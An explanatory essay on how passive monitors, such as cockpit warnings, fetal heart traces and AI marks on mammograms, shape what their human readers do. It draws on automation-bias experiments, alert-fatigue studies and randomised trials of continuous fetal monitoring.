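# When passive monitors become controllers through the people who read them

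## Monitors, controllers and the person between them

A passive monitor reports on a process to a person and has no technical means of changing that process. The engine-fire message in an airliner's cockpit is an example: it appears on a screen, and a pilot has to shut the engine down. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described a simulator study in which researchers showed pilots a false engine-fire message during a flight. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

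The message had no connection to the fuel supply. But pilots do not shut down healthy engines unprompted, so the message led to nearly all of those shutdowns.

Passive monitors are common where mistakes can do serious harm. Hospitals use them to watch for sepsis and to trace a baby's heartbeat during labour, judges and child-welfare staff read risk scores, and AI companies run software that watches their own AI systems. People often defend such tools as safe because the software only provides information and a person makes the decision, so the software controls nothing. Whether that defence works depends on how the person responds to the display, and people err both by following wrong outputs and by rejecting correct ones. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting, under extreme stress, their combat system's correct identification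 of it as a civilian airliner (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

### The control loop

In a control loop, a sensor measures a process, the measurement leads to an action, and the action changes the process, which the sensor then measures again. The controller is whatever receives the information and acts on the process in response, such as a thermostat or a pilot. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies an established method of hazard analysis to AI. It draws every system as a controlled process, sensors, a controller, and the actuators through which the controller acts. These diagrams include people and organisations as well as machines.

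In the cockpit, the engine is the process, the detectors and the screen are on the sensor side, the pilot is the controller, and the shut-off is the actuator. The pilot cannot see inside the engine, so they act on a picture of it put together from the gauges, the sounds and the screen. Safety engineers call this picture the controller's process model. A display works by changing that picture. If the picture is wrong, a pilot can reason well and still do harm. This fits a point Barrett and colleagues stress, that a control system can become dangerous while every component is doing exactly what its designers intended.

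A person who reads a monitor and acts on what it shows closes a control loop that includes the monitor. If the person never acts, the loop stays open. Whether the loop is closed depends on the staff, their training and the procedures around them, so nobody can tell by inspecting the monitor alone.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate observation from control, mostly because laws and standards for AI use the words interchangeably. They use a definition of control from the management literature: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". By this definition, the fire message has no control. Control in this sense happens before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next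 one.

They add that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control to do so. Their example is an anomaly detector that alerts a person, who then uses some control to intervene. A monitor installed to prevent accidents therefore has to be part of a control loop.

Where the control loop begins and ends depends partly on how one draws the system. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory with an automated production line and a human inspector who rejects bad products. One can draw the inspector as separate from the line and overseeing it, or as part of a single system that controls its output partly through the inspector. They leave the choice to management but insist that it affects how people run the plant. That seems right, but it also means that one can conclude very little about safety from the label "oversight only", since drawing the same factory differently removes the label.

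### Three meanings of "no control"

Much of the confusion comes from a phrase that can mean at least three things.

Calling a monitor passive can mean that it has no technical way to act. An engineer can check this by inspecting the wiring or the software permissions, and the result stays valid until somebody changes them. This limit is useful because a fire warning with no connection to the fuel supply cannot shut down an engine when the crew disagrees.

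"Passive" can also mean that the tool has no causal effect on outcomes. Inspecting the wiring cannot establish this, because the claim is about whether outcomes differ with and without the display. In the simulated flights to San Francisco, the claim was about as wrong as it could be.

It can also mean that the tool is not responsible for the decision, because a rule, a contract or a professional duty assigns it to a person. Lawyers have their own tests for whether that person really makes the decision. Software that informs or advises such a person is called decision support.

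A monitor can easily determine outcomes without having any means of acting or any responsibility. If a clerk approves whatever a score recommends, for example, the score determines nearly every outcome. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve a predetermined computer decision, and they regard this as a veneer of oversight on an automated process. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and points out that intervening takes both an understanding of when to act and the power to do it. It warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. One of its examples is software that highlights suspect regions in a head scan and displays a probability of bleeding, while a radiologist makes the diagnosis.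 If the radiologist had no time to look beyond the highlighted regions, the software would largely determine the diagnosis, but the radiologist would still be answerable for it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a finer scale for the tools themselves. It divides work into four stages, each of which a machine can take over to a greater or lesser degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A passive monitor stops after the analysis. A cockpit warning system that displays "Engine fire" has done only that much. If it displays "Shut down the left engine", it has also chosen an action, though the pilot still has to carry it out. If the system shut down the engine itself, it would perform all four stages.

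Analysis and choice are less separate than the scheme implies. If people are trained to respond to a message in one fixed way, showing them the message comes close to recommending that response. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves hold that automation changes what people do rather than just taking over part of it, so a tool that stops after the analysis can still change how its reader chooses.

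### Automation bias

Psychologists have studied one such alteration, automation bias, for some thirty years. It is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of professional pilots in computerised cockpits, describes it as a mental shortcut that replaces vigilant information seeking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts wrongly because of the machine's output, as the pilots did with the false fire, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert.

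The most cited experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation. Each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each. Half of the students had only the instruments. The other half also had the aid, a box on the screen that announced events and showed which response to make. The researchers told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid might not be.

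The aid then failed twelve times by design. It displayed nothing during six events, and on six other occasions it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Skitka writes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six, or 65%. Nine of the 39 students in that analysis followed all six and only one followed none, although the correct information was on the screen the whole time.

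The aided students did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. The published abstract states that people without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. By a rough calculation from the averages in Skitka's report, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly, about 2 fewer where it was silent and about 4 fewer where it was wrong, which leaves the aided group 5 ahead. The balance would look different if the aid had failed more often, or if one of those 6 lost responses had involved a real engine.

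The aid was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but the students on average guessed about 82% for both. They followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so blind faith is not a good explanation of their errors either. The students who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map, so the way responsibility is assigned may affect how carefully people check their instruments.

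Skitka tested several simple remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. The experiment found no measurable benefit from adding a second crew member, from telling people they must verify the aid's directives, or from printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission.

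There are two reasons to be careful in applying these results to passive monitors. The participants were students earning course credit, although the study of the false fire message suggests that professionals are also susceptible. The aid also went one stage further than a monitor that only analyses, because it recommended actions, so the results are weaker evidence about a bare gauge or score. But the aid could not press any buttons, so the results are still strong evidence that a tool can have an effect without the technical means to act.

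The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a periodic review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that automation bias persists with these newer tools, including in medical diagnosis. It adds that the evidence for this bias in work with generative AI has grown since the previous edition in January 2025. The size of the bias and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. Possible remedies listed in the report include giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance and making them think slowly before they accept a suggestion. The report also notes that researchers have little access to data on real use and few long-term studies.

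In one experiment behind that conclusion, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error, and others only had to flag it. Those with the extra work corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. Because every participant saw suggestions, the study shows what makes over-reliance better or worse, but not how people would have done without suggestions.

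Kahn and colleagues compared people's answers before and after advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features, then received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9% of the time, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so 3.9% of the time. The researchers think military education may explain the gap. Another possible reason is that the cadets were much better at the task before any advice arrived (77% correct in practice rounds against 52%), and somebody who already knows the answer has less reason to switch. Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, so some of what is called automation bias may be a response to advice in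 general.

### The effect of the display

These experiments all concern the effect of the display, which is the chance that a person acts when shown an alert minus the chance that they act in the same case without it. A positive effect means that the alert makes people more likely to act, whether acting is right or wrong, so it is not in itself a bias or a fault.

The second half of the subtraction, what the person would have done without the alert, is hard to measure because nobody can both see and not see an alert at once. Skitka and colleagues used a separate group for comparison. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), the same 51 participants recorded a decision about each medical image, saw the AI's output, and decided again. Measured against the images' original labels, the output turned 184 wrong decisions into right ones and 59 right decisions into wrong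 ones, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. By those figures, the display changed about one decision in ten.

The researchers then checked the answers against an independent standard set by radiologists. On the 27 images they counted as unambiguous, the output helped 61 decisions and harmed 40, a gain of only 1.5 points. We can therefore know quite precisely how often a display changes people's minds and still be unsure how much good it does, because measuring the good requires a trustworthy record of what was really there.

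In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are real problems. It detects 90% of these, which gives 90 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 cases, which gives 495 false alarms. The reader sees 585 alerts, and about 15% of them are real. The monitor performs respectably, but most of its alerts are false because real problems are rare.

Now suppose that readers act on 70% of the flagged cases and would have acted on 20% of them without the display. The display then raises the rate of action by 50 percentage points, so readers act on about 290 of the 585 flagged cases only because of it. About 250 of those cases are false alarms and 45 are real problems.

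| Share of flagged cases acted on | Actions on real problems | Actions on false alarms | Change in actions due to the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63 | about 347 | about +290 |
| 20%, the same as without the display | 18 | 99 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −117 |

Whether 45 extra responses to real problems justify 250 needless ones depends on what the response is. Needless second looks do little harm, but needless surgeries or police visits may do far too much. In either case, people took about 290 actions because of a tool that cannot act itself.

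The weakest assumption in the example is that readers act on true and false alerts at the same rate. A reader with good independent evidence might act on 90% of the true alerts and 30% of the false ones. With the same monitor and the same 20% starting point, the display would then cause 63 actions on real problems and about 50 on false alarms, a much better result. Automation bias brings the two rates closer together, because it leads readers not to look at the independent evidence.

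Readers may also pay less attention to alerts, or stop responding to them, after seeing many that are false or unimportant. This is called alert fatigue. Somebody who finds that 495 of 585 alerts were false has reason to distrust the alerts and may start dismissing them without checking. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described losing trust after too many false alarms and then overriding most alerts, appropriate or not. Those responsible for quality and safety feared a missing alert more than a superfluous one, which helps to explain why the false alarms continue.

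The decline can begin at different points. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study of 20 junior doctors in Australia, doctors missed some alerts, read others superficially using mental shortcuts, and found others took too much effort to interpret. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on body-worn monitors, found that 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerting reported negative effects, and in some cases staff had deliberately switched alarms off. The evidence on how the number of alerts affects staff is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overriding than nurses who received fewer than 10, but that finding rests partly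 on the nurses' own reports from a single point in time.

In the worked example, "ignoring every alert" could describe two kinds of ward. On one, readers act on 20% of the flagged cases, just as they would without the monitor. The display has no effect, so the monitor has no control in the causal sense. It also protects nobody, since 72 of the 90 real problems it correctly flagged get no response, the same number as without the monitor.

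On the other ward, readers have come to treat an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, and they dismiss every flagged case. The display now lowers the rate at which they act on these cases by 20 percentage points. Without the alerts, they would have acted on 117 of them, including 18 real problems.

A monitor's silence can still affect readers who ignore its alerts. The monitor missed 10 real problems among the 9,415 cases it did not flag. At the same 20% rate, readers working alone would have acted on two of them. Ward staff who ignore alarms may still make fewer rounds because the monitor is there, and then they miss those two as well.

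## Fetal heart monitors in labour

Hospitals seldom know how often their staff would have acted without a monitor. Researchers have come close to measuring this for the machine that traces a baby's heartbeat during labour. In trials that began in the 1970s, they assigned tens of thousands of women, mostly at random, to different methods of monitoring and recorded how the babies were born and how they fared.

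Fetal heart monitors used in labour are called cardiotocographs. Doctors and midwives had listened to babies' hearts during labour since the nineteenth century, and manufacturers began selling machines that did so continuously in the late 1960s, according to FIGO (2024), the international federation of obstetricians' societies. The machines were meant to help doctors and midwives notice babies running short of oxygen early enough to prevent deaths and brain damage.

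### From the trace to a caesarean

Most cardiotocographs use two sensors on belts around the mother's abdomen. One picks up the baby's heartbeat by ultrasound and the other measures the pressure of the contractions. Staff can also clip an electrode to the baby's scalp once the waters have broken. The machine plots heart rate and contractions together, on paper or a screen, so that staff can see how the heart responds to each contraction. It cannot act on the mother or the baby, so it is a passive monitor.

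Reading the trace takes training, and Ostrem-Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low (2026) define the terms in *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*, a bulletin of the American College of Nurse-Midwives. A normal baseline is between 110 and 160 beats a minute, and the rate should fluctuate around it by 6 to 25 beats. Brief rises (accelerations) are a good sign. Dips (decelerations) may or may not be harmless, so staff look at their shape and timing. An early deceleration reaches its lowest point at the peak of the contraction, and a late one after the peak. When a healthy baby becomes dangerously short of oxygen, the dips recur and deepen while the normal fluctuation fades, generally over about an hour.

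A normal trace is strong evidence that the baby has enough oxygen, but most abnormal patterns are weak evidence that it does not. *Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section* (Gutvirtz, Pariente and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1996 study of certain abnormal patterns associated with cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement. Of the babies with those patterns, 99.8% did not have the disorder. As in the worked example of the monitor with 495 false alarms, most alarms are false largely because the condition is rare. Staff also disagree about what a trace means, and the same person may read the same trace differently on another day.

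Staff respond to an abnormal trace in different ways. Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017) describe the usual steps in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. Staff may take a little blood from the baby's scalp and test its acidity, which rises when oxygen runs short. If the result is bad, or if they decide not to wait for a test, they deliver the baby quickly, which can mean using forceps or a vacuum cup, or performing a caesarean. Staff make each of these decisions, but once they suspect that a baby is short of oxygen, they often regard an emergency caesarean as the only safe response, so their reading of the trace can largely determine how the baby is delivered.

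### Randomly assigning the monitor

Staff tend to use continuous monitoring for the labours that worry them most, so comparing women who had it with women who did not would be misleading unless the monitoring was assigned at random.

Unlike in most medical trials, the researchers in these trials assigned a source of information rather than a treatment that acts on the body. The staff chose the treatment and could order a caesarean in either group. Apart from chance and flaws in the trials, any difference in caesareans between the groups must have come from the monitoring's effect on the labour or on the people in the room.

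Alfirevic and colleagues included 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. In 12 of them, staff listened to the baby's heart at intervals in the comparison group, using a trumpet-shaped stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device. The other trial compared continuous with intermittent use of the monitor. No trial had an unmonitored group, so the results show what a continuous trace adds to occasional listening.

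| Outcome | Trials (women) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Per 1,000 with listening | Per 1,000 with continuous trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean | 11 (18,861) | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) | 36 | 59 |
| Instrumental birth | 10 (18,615) | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) | 102 | 118 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 9 (32,386) | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) | 3 | about 1.5 |
| Death during or soon after labour | 11 (33,513) | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) | 3 | 3 |
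| Cerebral palsy | 2 (13,252) | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) | 3 | 4 |

A relative risk of 1.63 means caesareans were 63% more common with the continuous trace. A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for deaths and cerebral palsy include 1, so the data are compatible with no difference in either.

For every 1,000 women, continuous monitoring led to about 23 more caesareans, 16 more instrumental births and 1.5 fewer babies with seizures. Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that this comes to 15 extra caesareans for each seizure prevented. Caesareans were rare in these trials by modern standards. If 15% of women monitored by listening alone had a caesarean, and the relative risks stayed the same, the figure would be 61.

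The evidence has serious weaknesses. The reviewers rate its quality as moderate for seizures and low for the other four outcomes, where they consider further research likely to change the estimates. Staff always knew which women had the continuous trace. All but one of the trials date from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and the later one, in New Delhi, had only 100 women. Only two of the trials comparing continuous monitoring with listening were of high quality. Together they gave a relative risk for caesareans of 1.27, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.83, so these two trials alone leave it uncertain whether monitoring increased caesareans. Equipment and training have since improved, but Alfirevic and colleagues note that most later technical developments have brought no substantial clinical benefit, so the old results may still apply.

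### Did staff react to the trace?

Continuous monitoring could lead to more caesareans even if nobody acts on the trace. The belts and wires rule out a birthing pool and make it hard for a woman to move around, and staff may attend to the trace instead of to her. Either could make labour go worse, and so make a caesarean more likely.

One way to test this is to look at why staff operated. They performed caesareans for an abnormal heart rate or acidic blood on 241 of 16,786 women with the continuous trace (14 per 1,000) and 96 of 16,593 women without it (6 per 1,000). The relative risk was 2.38 (confidence interval 1.89 to 3.01). By a rough calculation from the ten trials that reported both totals, the rise in these caesareans was about two-thirds as large as the rise in caesareans overall.

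The recorded reason is only the staff's own account, though. In a trial in Athens, the continuous trace led to about 22 more caesareans for an abnormal heart rate or acidic blood but only about 6 more in total. Some of those women would probably have had a caesarean anyway, and the trace may only have changed the reason staff wrote down.

A trial in Denver, published in 1976, comes closer to isolating the effect of the display. All 483 high-risk women in the trial had a monitor attached, and staff could see the trace for 242 of them. For the other 241, the researchers switched off the bedside display and recorded the trace on a covered monitor in the hallway, while staff listened to the fetal heart at intervals. Researchers now call this a silent trial, meaning that the monitor runs on live cases but the people who act cannot see its output. Doctors performed caesareans on 40 women in the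 visible group and 16 in the hidden group. Since both groups had the equipment attached, restricted movement is a poor explanation for the difference.

Other evidence also counts against restricted movement as the explanation. If lying still made labour slower or more painful, we would expect more use of epidurals and oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions, but the review found no clear difference in either. Women in the listening groups may well have spent labour on their backs too, as was common at the time. Ostrem-Niemcewicz and colleagues also describe trials in which low-risk women had a trace of only about 20 minutes when they arrived at the hospital. Women who had this short trace were 30% more likely to have continuous monitoring later. They may also have had more caesareans (relative risk 1.20, interval 1.00 to 1.44), with no difference in harm to the babies. Wearing a belt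 for 20 minutes is unlikely to have caused this, but an ambiguous trace gives staff a reason to keep monitoring.

Bedside care is harder to exclude as an explanation. In Denver, staff had to go to the bedside to listen at intervals, which may have helped the women. A large trial in Dublin helps test this because all of its nearly 13,000 women had one-to-one care. Caesareans rose only from 144 with intermittent listening to 158 with continuous monitoring, which could easily be chance. But instrumental births rose by 121, from 407 to 528, and the number that staff attributed to an abnormal trace or acidic blood rose by 115, from 75 to 190.

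Reactions to the trace therefore probably explain most of the additional operations, and bedside care may explain some of the rest. These reactions need not be automation bias, since staff who cannot tell a false alarm from a real one, and who may lose a baby if they guess wrong, can have good reasons to operate.

### Was it worth the operations?

Defenders of continuous monitoring can cite the reduction in newborn seizures, and they argue that the trials were too small to detect rare harms. Alfirevic and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 50,000 women to show that monitoring prevents one death in 1,000 births, which is more than all the trials they reviewed had combined.

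A better test might count only the deaths that monitoring could prevent. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016) cites an older analysis that found 7 deaths from lack of oxygen during labour among about 9,400 women with continuous monitoring, and 17 among about 9,200 without. The difference is barely statistically significant and depends heavily on the Athens trial, which had no such deaths with continuous monitoring and six without. Alfirevic and colleagues consider that trial to be at high risk of bias, partly because assigning women by coin toss produced groups of suspiciously unequal size. The Dublin trial had seven such deaths in each group.

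Some of the disagreement is about values. In *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues, 2025), an obstetrician describes a mother whose baby died after intermittent monitoring. The obstetrician could help a woman recover from a kind of birth she had not wanted, but thought nobody fully recovers from the death of a child. On that view, many unnecessary caesareans might be justified to prevent one death. But the argument requires evidence that monitoring prevents deaths, and caesareans also carry risks for the mother, including infection, blood clots and complications in later pregnancies.

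In *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, Sartwelle and Johnston (2018) concede that the trials may have been too small, but argue that the people who use the machine should produce the studies that justify it. Their article is a polemic against lawsuits over cerebral palsy, and Sartwelle works at a law firm, but their point about the burden of proof is reasonable when the known downside is surgery. They also argue that cerebral palsy is still as common as in 1970, despite far more monitoring and caesareans. This is weaker evidence, because much else has changed since then. Most cerebral palsy also originates before labour, so even an excellent monitor could prevent only a small part of it.

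Critics reply that preventing the seizures may not have prevented lasting harm. Ostrem-Niemcewicz and colleagues cite a follow-up of babies who had seizures, which found that equal numbers in the two groups had cerebral palsy at age four. Alfirevic and colleagues are more cautious. They mention a study in which some teenagers who had had seizures as newborns had normal intelligence but did badly on certain detailed tests, and they call for long-term studies of the trial babies to look for such problems.

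Gutvirtz and colleagues followed children born by caesarean during labour at an Israeli hospital. Of the 14,333 operations, 59% were for a worrying trace and the rest were for stalled labour. Similar proportions of children in the two groups had a neurological diagnosis by age 18 (8.3% and 8.8%). The researchers suggest that prompt surgery may have prevented brain damage, but similar rates would also be expected if most of the babies with worrying traces had been well all along. The study included no babies whose doctors let labour continue despite a worrying trace, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

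Critics of continuous monitoring can also overstate its effect on caesarean rates. Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse call it an important driver of the long rise in caesareans, which they say now account for a third of births in the United States. In the trials, 3.6% of women in the listening groups had a caesarean, and a 63% increase on that gives about 6%. Most of the gap between 6% and a third must have other causes, unless monitoring has a much larger effect in modern hospitals than it had in the trials.

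### INFANT: adding alerts to the trace

Brocklehurst thought the most likely reason for the disappointing results was that the trace is hard to read during a busy labour. A retrospective study of 38 babies born severely short of oxygen supports this view. The trace had been abnormal for 87% of them, and when the abnormality was severe, staff took an average of 128 minutes to recognise it. In another study, staff failed to respond to clear warning signs in half of the deaths that probably resulted from labour. Staff can evidently overlook some traces for hours, even though others lead them to operate on healthy babies.

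The INFANT trial tested software intended to help staff interpret the trace. The program extracted the baseline, fluctuations, accelerations, decelerations and contractions, and displayed alerts colour-coded by the severity of the abnormality. On recordings of past labours, it had matched expert obstetricians. In labours that ended in stillbirth, it had raised the alarm more than six hours before staff acted. The trial compared continuous monitoring with and without the software, in women whom staff had already decided to monitor continuously.

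INFANT included 47,062 women, more than all the trials in the Cochrane review combined. De Vries and colleagues quote its published conclusion that computerised interpretation "does not improve clinical outcomes for mothers or babies", and cite a later review of trials of AI and computer analysis of these traces that found no improvement in outcomes for newborns.

The software's success on recordings did not carry over to live labours. Staff may have noticed the same abnormalities themselves, or dismissed the alerts. They may also have acted sooner without doing any good, because most of the babies were well or the harm had already happened. INFANT's finding about health cannot show which of these occurred. It is strong evidence that the alerts did little good, but much weaker evidence about whether they changed what staff did.

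### Why hospitals keep the trace

More than 85% of women in labour in the United States have continuous monitoring, although the main American professional bodies have cautioned against using it routinely in low-risk pregnancies. To find out why, De Vries and colleagues spent 121 hours in 2018 and 2019 observing a labour ward with about 4,500 births a year, and formally interviewed six people who worked there. The ward's policy supported intermittent listening for low-risk women, but most of them started continuous monitoring at admission.

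The staff knew the research, so lack of knowledge does not explain this. Some worried about missing a sudden change between two checks. A nurse-midwife said the definition of high risk kept expanding, so that few women still counted as low-risk. The director of nursing called continuous monitoring "the tradition". Training, hospital procedures, beliefs about what patients want and the flow of work on the ward also encouraged its use. Staff mentioned fear of lawsuits too, but denied it was their main reason.

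Courts can also help keep a custom in place. In earlier research, the same group found that American courts usually side with common practice when it conflicts with the evidence. A doctor who follows the evidence and listens at intervals may therefore be harder to defend than one who does what everybody else does. A study of one hospital with six formal interviews cannot show how much each of these reasons matters, or whether they apply in other countries.

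Staff also use the trace for practical purposes that have little to do with detecting a lack of oxygen. Midwives in another study that De Vries and colleagues cite called the machine a babysitter and a partner. On the American ward, screens showed the traces everywhere the researchers went, including the nurses' stations and the staff meeting room, so staff could follow a labour from outside the woman's room. Without the machine, somebody has to go to each woman and listen, under many guidelines at least every 15 minutes for most of labour and every 5 minutes towards the end. Alfirevic and colleagues point out that staff with several other tasks find this schedule hard to keep.

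## Software that marks suspicious spots in mammograms and colonoscopies

Staff interpret a cardiotocograph's trace themselves. Radiologists and bowel specialists now use software that also interprets the image and marks places where there may be a cancer or a growth. In most uses the software is still a passive monitor, since a doctor decides whether to call a woman back for more tests or remove a growth from the bowel. But the marks can affect where the doctor looks, and perhaps how well the doctor looks when the software is off.

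### What the doctor sees, and when

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested a commercial program that scores suspicious spots from 0 to 100. The program marks any spot that scores 10 or more and displays the highest score for each breast below the images. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a camera through the bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera out. Colonoscopy software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer, and some systems also make a sound.

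Hospitals can show radiologists the marks only after they have read the image themselves. By then they have searched the whole image unguided, and the marks only draw their attention back to spots they passed over. Hospitals can also show the marks from the start, which makes it tempting to go straight to the marked spots and skim the rest. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reviews older research on simpler forerunners of today's software. In one study, readers who saw the marks alongside the image worked faster than unaided readers but detected less. Other studies found that a poorly performing program did significant harm when readers saw its marks from the start.

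The software can also sort the images before anyone looks at them, for example by sending the most suspicious ones to two radiologists and the rest to one. This changes what radiologists expect to find. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers (the sensitivity) and cleared 98% of the healthy women (the specificity). The study's radiologists, working without AI, caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

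Nobody had told the radiologists how common cancer was in the set. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed this and became readier to flag images as suspicious. Another possible reason is that a false alarm in a study doesn't send a woman for a biopsy. If expectations matter this much, radiologists might be less watchful when reading a pile of images labelled low-risk.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

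In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

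| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to needless tests for healthy women.

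The table implies that each group of radiologists also overruled the system on about a fifth of the images where it was right, since a wrong rating on those images meant rejecting a correct suggestion.

The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so we cannot calculate the effect of the display. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 12 images may have been harder than the others, although difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. The results also concern agreement on a category rather than cancers found. A suggested category goes further than a mark on the image, because doctors' next steps depend on the category.

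A simulated system that is wrong on 30% of images can show how far a wrong suggestion moves a professional's judgement, but the overall harm in a clinic depends on how often the real software is wrong. By a rough calculation from the table, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly. If the system had been wrong on 5% of images and they had responded in the same way, they would have rated about 77% correctly. But they might have responded differently, because people who rarely see a system fail may check it less. Real software may also fail more often on images that people find hard, whereas researchers can assign simulated errors to any image.

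Dratsch suggested safeguards to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, including Dratsch, had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms with AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Some radiologists could open a heat map of the area supposedly behind the suggestion, and some could also see a list of the case's features. In a second experiment, some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both. Radiologists in every group tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, and neither the explanations nor the videos made much difference. This resembles Skitka's finding that telling people to verify an aid's directives had no measurable benefit.

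### Cancers without a mark

Software can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study, published in July 2026, by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial program's marks. The program had marked 26 of the 40 cancers in the set. For the 14 it had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

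Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the images with unmarked cancers, they looked at 0.44 points a second with the program and 0.47 without it, and stayed on each point for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are much smaller than the fall in detection. Readers may well have looked at many of the cancers and judged them harmless, partly because the program hadn't marked them.

The program also falsely marked 14 mammograms of healthy women, yet readers' median specificity on these rose from 21% without the marks to 39% with them. The scores may explain this, since a low score can apparently reassure a reader who would otherwise have worried. On one normal mammogram, the program displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on that image when unaided, but only two did so with the program.

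The readers may also have become less willing to call any woman back. That would have made them miss more cancers, marked or unmarked, so the missing marks may have caused only part of the 32-point fall.

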